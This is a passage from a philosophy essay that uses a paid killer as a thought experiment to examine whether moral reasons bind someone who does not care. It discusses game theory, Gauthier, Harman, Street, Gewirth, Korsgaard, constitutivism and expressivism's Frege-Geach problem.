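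Many readers thought this would make morality fragile, since people could excuse themselves by ceasing to care. Foot answered that people who care about justice and other people's suffering don't need an inescapable command to make them act. She compared them to volunteers, and gave the example of the citizens of Leningrad, who defended their city against the Germans through a terrible siege. Their defense depended only on their shared devotion to the city, and this did not weaken them.

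This is a good answer to the fear that morality would collapse. But as Foot knew, it gives no reason to be moral to a man who never volunteered.

### Why agree not to kill?

Most people want to stay alive, though, and perhaps that is enough. Since Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, some philosophers have argued that people with quite selfish aims would agree to a rule against killing. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a gun and some food, and each can attack the other or refrain. In the table, the first number in each cell is how well Ann does and the second is how well Ben does.

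| | Ben refrains | Ben attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben refrains, Ann gets 4 points by attacking and 3 by refraining. If Ben attacks, she gets 1 by attacking and 0 by refraining. Attacking gains her one point either way, and the same is true for Ben. If both follow this reasoning, they both attack and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by refraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

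Ann and Ben would both gain two points from a rule that kept them from attacking. Suppose they set up such a rule, with a two-point penalty for attacking. Attacking someone who refrains now yields 2 instead of 4, and attacking an attacker yields −1 instead of 1. Ann can see that refraining is better in both cases, even if she doesn't care about Ben.

That calculation assumes that the penalty always follows an attack. If the chance of catching an attacker is *c*, the expected penalty is 2*c*, while the gain from attacking is still 1. Attacking is therefore the better choice whenever *c* is below one half. A harsher penalty would deter people at lower odds, but no penalty deters a killer who knows that nobody will catch him. He does best when everyone else obeys the rule and he breaks it, so he has good reason to vote for a law against murder and to teach others to respect it.

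### Gauthier and the visible character

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to close this gap in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He thought we should ask what sort of person it benefits us to be before we ask which act benefits us. A straightforward maximizer attacks whenever he expects to gain by it. A constrained maximizer refrains as long as he expects the other person to do the same, even when he could get away with attacking. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their characters better than by guessing, though not perfectly.

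A simplified version of his calculation uses the numbers in the table. Suppose nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer and they always recognise one another, so each of them gets 3. They recognise a straightforward maximizer with probability *d*, and when they do, they treat him as an enemy and he gets 1. When they don't, he exploits them and gets 4. On average he gets 4 − 3*d*, which is less than 3 when *d* is greater than one third, and in that case he would do better to become trustworthy.

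Gauthier then argued that if it is rational for people to have this character, it is also rational for them to act on it, even when breaking the rule would benefit them. Derek Parfit gave a good reason to doubt this step. Suppose a robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man might sensibly take a drug that makes him irrational for an hour, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Likewise, it might be best to have a trustworthy character even if it is not rational to keep the rules every time.

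The paid killer also has an easier option, which is to be honest with his friends and clients, who may value him for it, and shoot only people he will never deal with. The woman had nothing he wanted and no means of harming him, so they had no bargain to make. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual advantage does not protect those who have nothing to contribute, and gave animals and people born with severe disabilities as examples. Many critics have taken this as proof that mutual advantage is the wrong basis for morality. At the least, mutual advantage explains why people would want a rule against murder much better than it explains what is wrong with shooting her.

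### Murder, Incorporated

Gilbert Harman argued in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975) that moral "oughts" depend on understandings that people have actually reached, usually without saying so, by adjusting to one another. He thought this explained why most people take the duty not to harm others to be stronger than the duty to help them. On his account, everyone benefits if nobody harms anybody, but a strong duty to help would mostly benefit the poor and the weak, so the rich and the strong agreed only to a weaker one.

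Harman also accepted that some moral judgments don't apply to people outside the agreement. He imagined a man raised by a criminal organisation, Murder, Incorporated, to respect its members and despise everyone else. The organisation sends him to kill a bank manager, Ortcutt. Harman held that saying that someone morally ought not to do something implies that he has reasons that come from an agreement we share with him. This man has no such reasons, so Harman thought it would be a misuse of language to say that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, although we can call him an enemy and say that what he does is terrible.

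Harman in effect separates the evaluative claim from the deontic one. The killing can still be bad by our standards, but "he ought not to have done it" no longer applies to the killer. This is hard to believe as an account of how people speak. Most people would say that a hired killer ought not to kill. Learning about his upbringing might make them blame him less, but it would not make them think they had misused "ought". Harman would do better to say that the sentence is meaningful but false, or true only relative to our agreement. Agreements can also be unjust. If masters and slaves reached an understanding under threat of the whip, their agreement would not show that the slaves ought to obey.

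### Reasons from the standpoint of a valuer

Street's evolutionary argument led her to deny that values are independent of our attitudes. She defends instead a form of constructivism that does not require people to agree. On her view, a consideration is a reason for someone if the judgment that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of everything else that person values. The standards for this scrutiny come from what valuing something involves. Suppose a man says he has conclusive reason to save his daughter and knows that only a certain medicine will save her. If he sees no reason at all to get it, he does not really judge that he has conclusive reason to save her.

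People can therefore be wrong about their own reasons. The paid killer might think that nobody should shoot his daughter for money because nobody should do that to a harmless person. If so, his own values give him a reason not to shoot the woman, even if he hasn't noticed. But if he thinks only that nobody should shoot *his daughter*, he may be consistent in shooting the woman.

Allan Gibbard imagined the most extreme case, an ideally coherent version of Caligula, the notoriously cruel Roman emperor. This Caligula aims only to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has all the facts, makes no mistakes of reasoning, and holds no value that conflicts with this aim. Kantian constructivists argue that he would still be inconsistent. Street thinks he would not be, and she accepts that he would have most reason to torture people.

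Many philosophers think this refutes her theory. They are more certain that nobody could have most reason to torture people for its own sake than they are of any theory about what reasons are.

Street answers that the case is much stranger than it looks. We picture Caligula as a human being, and human beings almost always care about things that give them some reason not to torture, such as friends, safety, and a good opinion of themselves. The real emperor probably did too. A Caligula with no such values would be quite unlike any person we have met, so our confident reactions to people may not be a reliable guide to him. We can also say that he has reason to torture without approving of it, and we still have reasons to stop him, because those reasons come from our own values.

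The first answer reduces the number of Caligulas, but one would be enough for the objection. The second answer is more important. Much of what seems obvious about Caligula is that his victims' suffering is terrible and that everyone else should stop him, and Street can say both. She cannot say that he is overlooking a reason, but it is much less obvious that he is than that the suffering is terrible. So I do not think the example refutes her account of *reasons*.

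Constructivism is more troubling as an account of value. If the suffering of Caligula's victims is terrible only from the standpoint of people who share our values, then it is good from Caligula's standpoint, and neither standpoint is mistaken. If everyone had turned out like him, the suffering would have been bad only from the standpoint of its victims, who would presumably still have objected to their own suffering. People who are certain that torture would be bad even then have a strong reason to reject constructivism, but being certain only that torture is bad, and that one will never think otherwise, does not provide such a reason.

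### Jurjako and his critics

Marko Jurjako defends a view close to Street's in *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2024). In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2026), he says that a fact is a reason for a person to do something if and only if that person, when rational, is disposed to do it because of that fact. By "rational" he means little more than being good at pursuing one's aims and avoiding self-defeating patterns of thought and action. Like Williams and unlike the Kantians, he does not expect all rational people to arrive at the same reasons.

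One of the critics, Yifan Sun, mentions having a reason to call his mother when she is expecting the call. Jurjako says this is a reason for Sun, and not for everybody, because Sun cares about her. Someone whose mother had wrecked his life might have no reason to call. Sun replies that "he cares about her" is just as arbitrary a place to stop explaining as the realist's basic moral truths. Jurjako thinks it is at least a less surprising place to stop, since it is no mystery why what people care about should matter to them.

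The same question arises about Black's argument, because "people have reason to pursue what they want" looks like a normative claim. Tanyi (2026), in *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons*, points out that someone could accept that desires provide our reasons and still be a non-naturalist about what a reason *is*. Fischer's desire to win would then give him a reason to move his queen, but only because of an irreducibly normative truth about wanting. Jurjako replies that his formula is meant to explain both which facts are reasons and the relation between a fact and what it is a reason for. But he doesn't claim to define rationality in purely descriptive terms, so his account does not derive an "ought" from an "is" alone.

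Another objection, from David Enoch, is that if our reasons come from our attitudes, it is unclear why we should first correct those attitudes for ignorance and bad reasoning. We check a watch against a better clock because there is a correct time, but on such views there is no independent standard for our attitudes to match. Jurjako answers that any account of reasons has to allow people to be mistaken about them, as the man with the petrol is, and that correcting their attitudes allows for this without such a standard. He compares reasons to colours. Grass may be green only in relation to creatures with eyes like ours, but someone can still misjudge its colour in bad light. Tanyi doubts the comparison, because nothing much changes if colours depend on our eyes, whereas reasons that depend on us may lose their authority.

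Jurjako (2026), in *Précis of the Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, also uses games like Ann and Ben's to explain how people come to share reasons. He does not simply equate what people ought to do with the stable arrangements these games produce, because a person can fully understand an arrangement and still ask whether to take part in it. He admits that this question may have no definite answer. A rational person might ignore the reasons everyone else accepts without being mistaken about any fact. Jurjako thinks such a person's problem is practical, since someone stubborn and powerless who did this probably wouldn't live long enough to leave descendants.

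Sun worries that if no moral reason is independent of what people care about, the idea of a moral reason may have no point. Jurjako's hunch is that moral practice would survive this discovery, because humans are social creatures and most of them, most of the time, will find it reasonable to keep to widely shared rules. He says he knows of no study that tests this. The real Caligula's death gives his practical point some support, since even with an emperor's power he lasted less than four years before officers of his own guard killed him. But they killed him because he had made himself a danger to people close enough to strike back, which the man outside the flat has taken care not to do.

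## Can reason bind a killer who does not care?

Jurjako's stubborn rebel may come to a bad end, but he has not made a mistake. Kant hoped to show that someone like him has made one. He thought moral requirements come from reason itself, so they bind anyone who can act for reasons, whatever that person wants. If Kant was right, "he ought not to shoot her" has authority over the killer simply because he is acting, and that authority does not depend on God, separate moral facts or the killer's feelings.

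Some of Kant's successors try to derive such requirements from what it is to be an agent, someone who acts for reasons. In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), Ferrero explains that this strategy, called constitutivism, works only if the requirements follow from the nature of agency and being an agent is not optional.

The constitutivist strategy looks promising for modest requirements, such as taking the means to one's ends. Desire-based theorists had trouble explaining why people ought to do this. A constitutivist can say that a man who never did anything towards his supposed aims would not have aims at all. But by this requirement, the killer ought to step out of the doorway, since that is a means to his end. To show that he ought to spare the woman, constitutivists have to derive some concern for other people from the nature of agency.

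### Gewirth's argument

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth set out to do this in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Each step of his argument is something an agent supposedly has to accept from his own point of view. The killer's version would go like this:

1. I am acting for a purpose I have chosen, which is to earn my fee.
2. I regard this purpose as good, at least in the sense that it is worth achieving.
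3. I can't achieve this purpose, or hardly any other, without freedom and well-being.
4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
5. So other people ought not to take them from me. In other words, I have a right to them.
6. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent has the same right.
8. So I ought to respect the freedom and well-being of other agents, including this woman.

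Freedom here means controlling one's actions by one's own unforced choice, and well-being includes life and health. Shooting the woman deprives her of both freedom and well-being.

In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth argues that if the agent denied the fifth step, he would have to accept that other people may take away his freedom and well-being, and so that it is permissible for him not to have them. This would contradict his earlier claim that he *must* have them. The right he claims is still only "prudential", because he claims it for the sake of his own purposes and needn't care about anyone else's.

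The sixth step stops him from claiming the right for himself alone. Suppose he says he has it only because he is an excellent shot. He would then have to accept losing it if his eyesight failed, but the fifth step requires him to claim it for as long as he is an agent.

The argument becomes a moral one at the seventh step, where he grants everyone the claim he makes for himself.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains that Gewirth starts from value judgments that agents make whenever they act, so he isn't trying to derive an "ought" from plain facts about them. Strictly, he concludes only that every rational agent must *accept* that all agents have these rights. This is weaker than saying that they have them, because a belief that nobody can avoid might still be false. But the killer could hardly excuse himself by saying that the belief might be false,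 since he couldn't avoid holding it either.

### From his needs to hers

*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) notes that much of the criticism has focused on the move from prudential to moral rights. The killer can admit that the woman needs her life as much as he needs his, and that she has as much reason as he does to demand to be left alone. It doesn't follow that he has to do as she demands. A chess player needs his opponent to overlook a threat and knows that his opponent needs the same from him, but neither has to oblige the other.

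Gewirth can reply that at the fifth step the killer said other people *ought* to leave him alone, not merely that he wanted them to. If his being an agent is enough to give other people a duty to him, then his victim's being an agent is enough to give him a duty to her.

That is right, but it makes the fifth step harder to accept. "Other people ought not to kill me" could mean that the killer's needs give *them* a reason to spare him, or only that he can't achieve his own purposes unless they spare him. The argument from contradiction seems to support only the second meaning. He can think, without contradicting himself, "I need to stay alive, and nobody else has any reason to care whether I do." If we apply the second meaning to everyone, the killer has to accept only that the woman can't achieve her purposes unless he spares her, which he never denied.

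Martin Golding raised a related objection, that an amoral agent might not talk about rights at all. Such a man would say neither that others ought to leave him alone nor that they may harm him. Gewirth answered that even this man must think he ought to do whatever is necessary to save his own life. He must therefore think that he ought to be free to do it, which means that other people ought not to stop him. But if two shipwrecked men are swimming towards a plank that can hold only one of them, each may think that he ought, for his own sake, to get there first, without having to think that the other ought to let him.

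Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, wrote out Gewirth's argument for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. They found the argument valid after adding some premises that Gewirth had left out. One added premise is, roughly, that if something is possible and necessarily good for an agent, then it ought to be so. They describe this "ought" as instrumental, but their formula does not restrict it to the agent's own ends. Anyone who doubts that one person's needs create duties for everybody else will reject that premise, so the proof does not settle the main dispute.

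The 2024 defence of Gewirth argues that a prudent person has to identify with the role of an agent in general rather than with his particular purposes. This seems sensible because purposes change, but the killer can value what every agent needs and still want it only for himself.

Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, admits that Gewirth's main claim has met with "widespread scepticism" and offers a less ambitious argument, that people who already believe in equal human rights must interpret them as Gewirth did. This argument could matter a good deal to a court, but it does not bind the killer, who has no such belief.

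### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

In *The Sources of Normativity*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard starts from the fact that human beings can reflect on their desires, whereas other animals just act on theirs. When a person reflects on whether a desire is a reason to act, he can't act on it until he accepts that it is. So the killer has to decide that the money is a reason to shoot.

He decides by relying on what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which he values himself. People think of themselves as someone's friend, or as members of a religion or a profession, and they could not do certain things without ceasing to be who they are. Korsgaard thinks obligations come from these identities. She accepts that having one does not yet make anyone moral. A reflective person has to live by some law, but it could be an egoist's law of considering only his own interests.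 The killer might think of himself as a professional who always finishes a job.

Korsgaard argues that he needs some such identity because he is a human being, a reflective animal that can't act without reasons. He can't give this up as he could his profession. Once he understands this, he can ask whether it matters what such animals do. If he says it doesn't, then his professional pride doesn't matter either, and he has no reason to do anything. So to act at all, he has to value his own humanity.

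It isn't obvious that people have to value whatever gives them reasons. Thirst gives a man in the desert a reason to look for water, but he doesn't have to value being thirsty. Korsgaard could answer that he can wish his thirst away and still have other reasons, whereas without his humanity he would have none. That shows how much depends on his humanity, but it is less clear that he must therefore *value* it and not just rely on it. Korsgaard also allows that humanity, though a deeper identity, doesn't always override a person's other identities, so the killer might still have some obligation, as a professional, to shoot.

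Even if the killer has to value his own humanity, the argument still has to show that he must value the woman's. Korsgaard agrees with Gewirth's critics that consistency doesn't show this. It can make him admit that her humanity matters to her as his does to him, without making her humanity matter to him. She adds that if an argument from consistency did work, it would "work in the wrong way", because it would show that he owed it to *himself* to spare the woman, when it was meant to show that he owed it to her.

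Korsgaard argues instead that reasons are not private. Wittgenstein held that there could not be a language only one person could understand, and she thinks the same is true of reasons. If someone calls your name in the street, you can't hear it as mere noise. You can walk on, but then you are ignoring them, and you will probably feel you owe them an excuse.

Suppose the woman turns round, sees the gun and asks the killer how he would like it if someone did this to him. According to Korsgaard, he will realize that he would resent it, not just dislike it, and would think his own shooter had an obligation to stop. On this view, that obligation would come from his objecting, simply as a person, to being shot. The woman is also a person who objects to being shot, so he has the same obligation to her.

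This is a powerful appeal, and it might well work. But someone can understand a demand without having a reason to meet it, as a soldier can when the enemy orders him to surrender. Korsgaard herself notes that other people's demands, like our own desires, are strictly only candidates for being reasons, and the killer might consider the woman's plea and reject it. He might also say that in her place he would be terrified and would try to shoot first, but would not think that anyone had wronged him. Korsgaard doubts that anyone can hear such a plea and think only, "But then I am me, after all." Perhaps hardly anyone can, but to show that the killer is irrational, she needs to show that this response is incoherent, not just rare.

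### Agents and shmagents

Enoch argued in 2006 that constitutivism would fail even if derivations like these succeeded. He compared agency with chess. Someone who moves the pieces however he likes isn't playing chess, but that is a criticism only if he has a reason to play. Silverstein's *The Shmagency Question* (2015) gives the example of a player in a building about to collapse, who should leave even if there is a correct move to make.

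Suppose a philosopher proves that nobody counts as an agent unless he is required to respect other people. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever feature gives rise to the requirement. A shmagent does not, strictly speaking, act, and he is perfectly happy with that. The killer could similarly say that he doesn't care whether what he did counts as an action. To answer him, we would need a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, and Enoch thinks this reason can't come from the nature of agency.

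Ferrero and the American philosopher David Velleman reply that only an agent can ask this question. A chess player can stop playing while he considers whether to continue. But asking for reasons and weighing them is part of being an agent, so anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent already is one. Ferrero points out that this is true even of someone wondering whether to kill himself, who could stop being an agent but is looking for a good enough reason to do it.

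Enoch thinks this reply concentrates too much on the shmagent as an opponent in a debate. Suppose someone writes a philosophy paper arguing that writing philosophy papers corrupts the mind. The author may be in an awkward position, but the argument could still be sound, and other people who write papers would have to answer it. Similarly, even if no shmagent can consistently challenge us, we can ask why the norms of agency should matter to us, because being unable to escape something doesn't give it authority. In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch maintains that these norms may be as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have.

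Silverstein agrees that constitutivists should stop appealing to inescapability, since people escape agency whenever they fall asleep. An agent can sensibly ask whether to take a general anaesthetic, or whether to throw himself on a grenade to save his friends. But he is then asking what he has reason to do, and Silverstein thinks this question makes sense only from an agent's point of view. If so, the norms of agency leave no further question about reasons unanswered. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* goes further and argues that agents can have authoritative reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent. This seems right, since a man with a toothache has a reason to see a dentist even if he had no reason to have teeth.

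So the shmagency objection doesn't refute constitutivism, and it wouldn't help the killer much. He weighed an offer, made a plan and carried it out, so he is clearly an agent. If agency did commit him to respecting other people, he couldn't avoid the commitment by calling himself something else. His best defence is that nobody has yet derived that commitment from agency. Ferrero defends only the claim that agency is inescapable, and leaves open whether substantive norms follow from it.

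### A mistake or a bad character?

On Gewirth's view, people who kill are inconsistent, because they deny others a right that they must claim for themselves. This is probably true of many killers, since most people think that others ought not to harm them. But this criticism, like Street's, relies on something the killer already believes. A killer who expects nothing from other people except what he can force out of them may be callous and greedy, but neither Gewirth nor Korsgaard has shown a mistake in his reasoning.

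That matters less to his critics than it might seem. Suppose he notices that he has been inconsistent and fixes it by deciding that nobody has any rights, including himself. He doesn't complain when another gunman comes for him. His views are now consistent, but the woman is still dead. Hardly anyone would think better of him, so inconsistency can't have been our main objection to what he did. We also usually correct people's mistakes in reasoning without condemning them.

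A critic can therefore call the killing bad, or the killer cruel, without showing that his reasoning is illogical. She needs more to claim that he had a reason to stop regardless of what he cared about, a claim Williams suspected was bluff. But even then she doesn't need to find a contradiction in his thinking. Non-naturalists hold that he failed to respond to a reason that was there, and a man can do that while being consistent.

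The Kantians wanted to start from a premise the killer couldn't deny and use it to force him to admit he was wrong. Such a proof would be worth having, especially for anyone who worries that condemning him only sets one person's will against another's. But a man who shoots strangers for money may not care about being illogical, so the proof might not save the woman.

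## Can moral claims express attitudes and still be true?

Expressivists think that condemning the killer is, at bottom, taking a stand against what he did. Unlike the Kantians, they don't try to show that he made a mistake in reasoning. When the woman's brother calls the shooting wrong, he is expressing an attitude to it, not describing a fact that the killer has missed. Yet most expressivists today also say that the shooting really was wrong, that this is true, and that it would have been true whatever anyone thought. It isn't obvious that they are entitled to say all this.

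### From exclamations to plans

The philosopher A. J. Ayer defended an early and blunt version of the idea, called emotivism, in 1936. According to *Ayer's Ethical Theory* (2010), he held that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than "You stole that money", and the rest only shows the speaker's disapproval. In his theory, as Schroeder (2012) puts it in *Frege–Geach problem*, "wrong" works more like "dammit" than like "common". Ayer also thought that people use moral words to arouse feelings in others and get them to act, so "You ought to tell the truth" is partly an order to tell it. He concluded that moral judgments are neither true nor false.

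Charles Stevenson, an American emotivist, put the point differently. People do say "It's true that stealing is wrong", and nothing seems improper about it, so Stevenson's main claim was that moral sentences express attitudes rather than beliefs.

Hare complained in 1952 that the emotivists had made moral language too much like exclamations or commands. His own view, prescriptivism, is that moral language belongs to a wider family of *prescriptive* language, which people use to guide choices and which also includes commands. "He ought not to shoot her" is neither an order nor a cry of horror, but like an order, people use it to tell someone what to do.

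Since the 1980s, Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have developed the version called expressivism. They explain what a moral sentence means by describing the state of mind it expresses. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009), Gibbard recalls that in 1990 he described this state as "accepting a system of norms". He later described it as having a plan. Blackburn usually writes of approval and disapproval.

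### Expressing disapproval and reporting it

Subjectivism is an older view that sounds very similar. Subjectivists think "The shooting was wrong" means "I disapprove of the shooting", which is an ordinary report about the speaker and is true if the speaker disapproves.

Suppose the woman's brother says that the shooting was wrong and the client who paid for it says that it wasn't. If they are reporting their attitudes, the brother has said that he disapproves and the client has said that he himself doesn't. Both are telling the truth, and they haven't contradicted each other, just as two people don't when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not". This is hard to believe, because the client obviously means to reject what the brother said.

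If the brother and the client are expressing their attitudes, they do disagree. The brother is against the shooting and the client is content with it, and these attitudes conflict even though neither man has described anything. Stevenson compared such disputes to conflicts of intention. If a wife intends the family to spend August at the sea and her husband intends it to stay at home, they disagree even if each knows exactly what the other intends.

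"Grass is green" expresses the speaker's belief that grass is green, but it is about grass, and it would be true even if the speaker had never thought about grass. Expressivists say that "The shooting was wrong" expresses disapproval in the same way. In saying this, they are not claiming that the speaker's disapproval makes the shooting wrong.

### An explanation of the gap

Expressivists have an explanation of why no list of facts yields an "ought". On their view, a person could believe every fact on the list and still not object to the shooting, because an objection isn't another belief. Köhler (2021), in *How to Have Your Quasi-Cake and Quasi-Eat It Too*, notes that expressivists build a commitment to "no ought from an is" into how they distinguish moral judgments from descriptive ones.

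Gibbard used a similar thought to argue for expressivism. As Salinger (2023) explains in *Expressivism and moral independence*, Gibbard pointed out that two people can agree about all the ordinary facts and still disagree about what it is rational to do, without talking past each other or misusing a word. He inferred that no definition of "rational" would capture their disagreement, and that philosophers can at most usefully analyse what it is to *judge* something rational.

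This is a good argument against defining "rational" or "wrong" in descriptive words, but it counts only against such definitions. The gap between "is" and "ought" isn't evidence for expressivism in particular, because its main rivals predict the gap too. Non-naturalists expect a gap in meaning because they think wrongness is a further fact. Naturalists like Boyd expect one because two words can stand for the same property without meaning the same thing. A logical gap isn't evidence for expressivism either, because universal claims and claims about the future also don't follow logically from the evidence for them, and nobody thinks those claims express attitudes.

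Expressivists do better at explaining motivation. If thinking an act is wrong amounts to being against it, it is clear why people usually avoid doing what they think is wrong. Many of their rivals need a separate explanation of why believing an act is wrong would motivate anyone.

They do worse in explaining why some moral arguments are valid.

### The Frege-Geach problem

Consider this argument, in which "murder" can simply stand for killings like the paid one:

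- Murder is wrong.
- If murder is wrong, getting your brother to murder is wrong.
- Therefore, getting your brother to murder is wrong.

The argument is plainly valid. But someone can assert its second premise without disapproving of murder. A killer might see nothing wrong with murder and still agree that *if* it were wrong, getting your brother to do it would be wrong too.

So if "murder is wrong" gets its meaning from the disapproval it expresses, it seems to mean one thing in the first premise and something else inside the second. The argument would then rely on an ambiguity. Woods (2017), in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, compares this to inferring that Barclays is the edge of a river because Barclays is a bank.

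Peter Geach and John Searle raised this objection independently in the 1960s. Geach credited the idea behind it to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who had distinguished the content of a sentence from the act of asserting it. The same difficulty arises with questions and denials. A person who asks "Is murder wrong?" isn't condemning murder, but "Murder is wrong" answers the question.

Hare replied in 1970 that everyone has to explain how words contribute to longer sentences. "This is not green" is true in different circumstances from "This is green", but nobody concludes that "green" has changed its meaning. We only need a rule for how "not" affects the meaning of the whole sentence. In *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* (2008), Schroeder says that this answers the original charge of ambiguity, but that expressivists still have to supply such a rule for "not", "if", "or" and every other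 way of building sentences, and show that the rules make the right arguments valid.

Some philosophers hoped to avoid this work with a thin notion of truth, on which "It is true that murder is wrong" means no more than "Murder is wrong". If moral sentences can be true in this sense, perhaps moral arguments can be valid in the usual way. Woods adapts an example from Jamie Dreier that shows why this isn't enough. Suppose people say "Bob is hiyo" only to greet Bob. We could agree that "It is true that Bob is hiyo" is just another way to greet him, but we still wouldn't know what "If Bob is hiyo, he is in Princeton" meant.

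Blackburn first proposed that an "if" sentence expresses an attitude to a combination of attitudes. So the second premise expresses disapproval of being against murder but not against getting your brother to do it. Someone who accepts both premises but not the conclusion therefore has a combination of attitudes that she herself disapproves of.

Mark van Roojen found the flaw in 1996. He replaced the second premise with "It is wrong to disapprove of murder without disapproving of getting your brother to murder." On Blackburn's account, this expresses exactly the same attitude as the original premise, so the new argument should also be valid. It isn't, because an attitude can be wrong to have without being mistaken about its object. Someone who accepts the new premises but not the conclusion disapproves of their own combination of attitudes, but they don't contradict themselves. Blackburn later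 said instead that sentences like the original premise express a commitment to accept certain patterns of attitude.

### Pairs of worlds and norms

Gibbard's solution is more systematic. He defines a *world* as a complete way the facts could be, and a *system of norms* as a complete set of rules about what is forbidden and permitted in every situation. He then pairs every world with every system of norms, and takes the content of a sentence to be the set of pairs at which it holds.

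"The killer fired" holds at every pair whose world contains the firing, and "Murder is wrong" holds at every pair whose norms forbid murder. "The killer did something wrong" depends on both the world and the norms, since it holds where the norms forbid something he does in that world. An argument is valid if its conclusion holds at every pair where all its premises hold.

For the argument about murder, all that matters about the norms is whether they forbid murder and whether they forbid getting your brother to murder, so there are four cases.

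| The norms forbid | Murder is wrong | If murder is wrong, getting your brother to murder is wrong | Getting your brother to murder is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | holds | holds | holds |
| only murder | holds | fails | fails |
| only getting your brother to murder | fails | holds | holds |
| neither | fails | holds | fails |

Both premises hold only under norms that forbid both acts, and under those norms the conclusion also holds. So the argument is valid, and "murder is wrong" means the same thing in both premises.

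The pairs also reproduce the gap between "is" and "ought", because learning the facts of the shooting rules out worlds but no systems of norms. But Singer used similar pairs without assuming expressivism, and a realist could treat the system of norms in each pair as a hypothesis about the moral facts.

Gibbard is an expressivist because of how he explains accepting a sentence. A person who accepts "Murder is wrong" has ruled out norms that permit murder, and to rule out norms is to decide how to live. Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, stress that he relies on consistency in planning. Someone who decides to court a woman commits himself not to intend anything inconsistent with courting her. Similarly, a person who accepts both premises about murder but rejects the conclusion has ruled out every pair of facts and norms, so she could not settle on a complete view of what the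 facts are and what to do without changing her mind about something.

### What does "not wrong" express?

On Gibbard's account, "Murder is not wrong" holds wherever "Murder is wrong" fails. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, argues that this hides a difficulty Nicholas Unwin had pointed out a few years earlier. There are three places to put a "not" in "Jon thinks that murder is wrong", but only two in "Jon disapproves of murder". The last column of the table gives Schroeder's own solution.

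| Jon's state of mind | As disapproval | As "being for" |
|---|---|---|
| He thinks that murder is wrong. | He disapproves of murder. | He is for blaming people for murder. |
| He does not think that murder is wrong. | He does not disapprove of murder. | He is not for blaming people for murder. |
| He thinks that murder is not wrong. | ? | He is for not blaming people for murder. |
| He thinks that not murdering is wrong. | He disapproves of not murdering. | He is for blaming people for not murdering. |

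Someone who has never considered the matter doesn't think murder is wrong, but he doesn't think it is permissible either. And someone who thinks murder is permissible need not think it is a duty. So expressivists need a separate attitude for the judgment that murder is permissible, and most have called it something like tolerance.

Expressivists have to explain why it is inconsistent to disapprove of murder and also tolerate it. Two beliefs are inconsistent when they couldn't both be true, and two intentions are inconsistent when nobody could carry out both. In each case a person has the same attitude to incompatible things. Someone who both disapproves of murder and tolerates it has different attitudes to the same thing, and Schroeder complains that expressivists simply assume that these attitudes are inconsistent. He compares expressivists to a woman who believes that permissibility and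 impermissibility are two unrelated properties, but adds that nothing could have both.

Schroeder thinks Gibbard's method only describes the state of mind that expressivists need. It picks out whatever state disagrees with thinking that murder is wrong, but gives no reason to believe that there is one. Gibbard's later version also left no room for regarding an act as optional, because his imaginary planners always decided either to do it or not to do it. Dreier proposed to let them be indifferent, which isn't the same as being undecided.

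Schroeder thinks the problem is that disapproval has too little structure. Suppose "Grass is green" expressed an attitude towards grass, "believing-green", that had no parts. We could not then say what "Grass is not green" expressed, or why it conflicted with "Grass is green". Ordinary beliefs avoid this problem because they have two parts, the general attitude of belief and what is believed, and the "not" can go into what is believed.

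So expressivists should divide disapproval in the same way. Schroeder suggests a general attitude of *being for* something, and treats disapproval of murder as being for blaming people for it. Thinking that murder isn't wrong is then being for *not* blaming people for it. Being for both is inconsistent, just as intending both is.

This also explains why the argument about murder is valid. A person who accepts the premises is for blaming people for murder, and for either not blaming them for murder or blaming them for getting their brothers to murder. If she denies the conclusion, she is also for not blaming them for getting their brothers to murder, and nobody could do all three things she is for.

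The repair forces expressivists to change their account of non-moral sentences too. "Murder is wrong and grass is green" is inconsistent with both "Murder is not wrong" and "Grass is not green". To explain both conflicts in the same way, an expressivist has to say that *every* sentence expresses being for something, including sentences about grass. Schroeder tried this in a book, where believing that grass is green becomes, roughly, being for proceeding as if it were green. Few people will find that more plausible than the view that some beliefs are about right and wrong, and Schroeder himself argued that the approach fails for words about time and possibility.

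Woods thinks Schroeder asks for too much, because we already know of different attitudes that clash, such as approving and disapproving of the same act, and someone may yet explain why they clash. Schroeder admits a few such cases, including believing something and doubting it. But he objects that expressivists need an unlimited number, because longer sentences require more and more new attitudes.

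This dispute is still open, but the burden is on the expressivists. Moral words behave just like descriptive ones in every kind of sentence, including "Max hopes that this is good" and "Max wonders whether this is good". People who think moral sentences express ordinary beliefs can easily explain this. Expressivists have explained how a few simple kinds of sentence work, and they have good reason to think that attitudes can be inconsistent, but they are still far from explaining a whole language.

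### Talking like a realist

Even if they succeed, it may still seem that the killing wouldn't *really* be wrong. In response, Blackburn tries to show that expressivists can say nearly everything about morality that tempts people to become realists. He calls this project quasi-realism.

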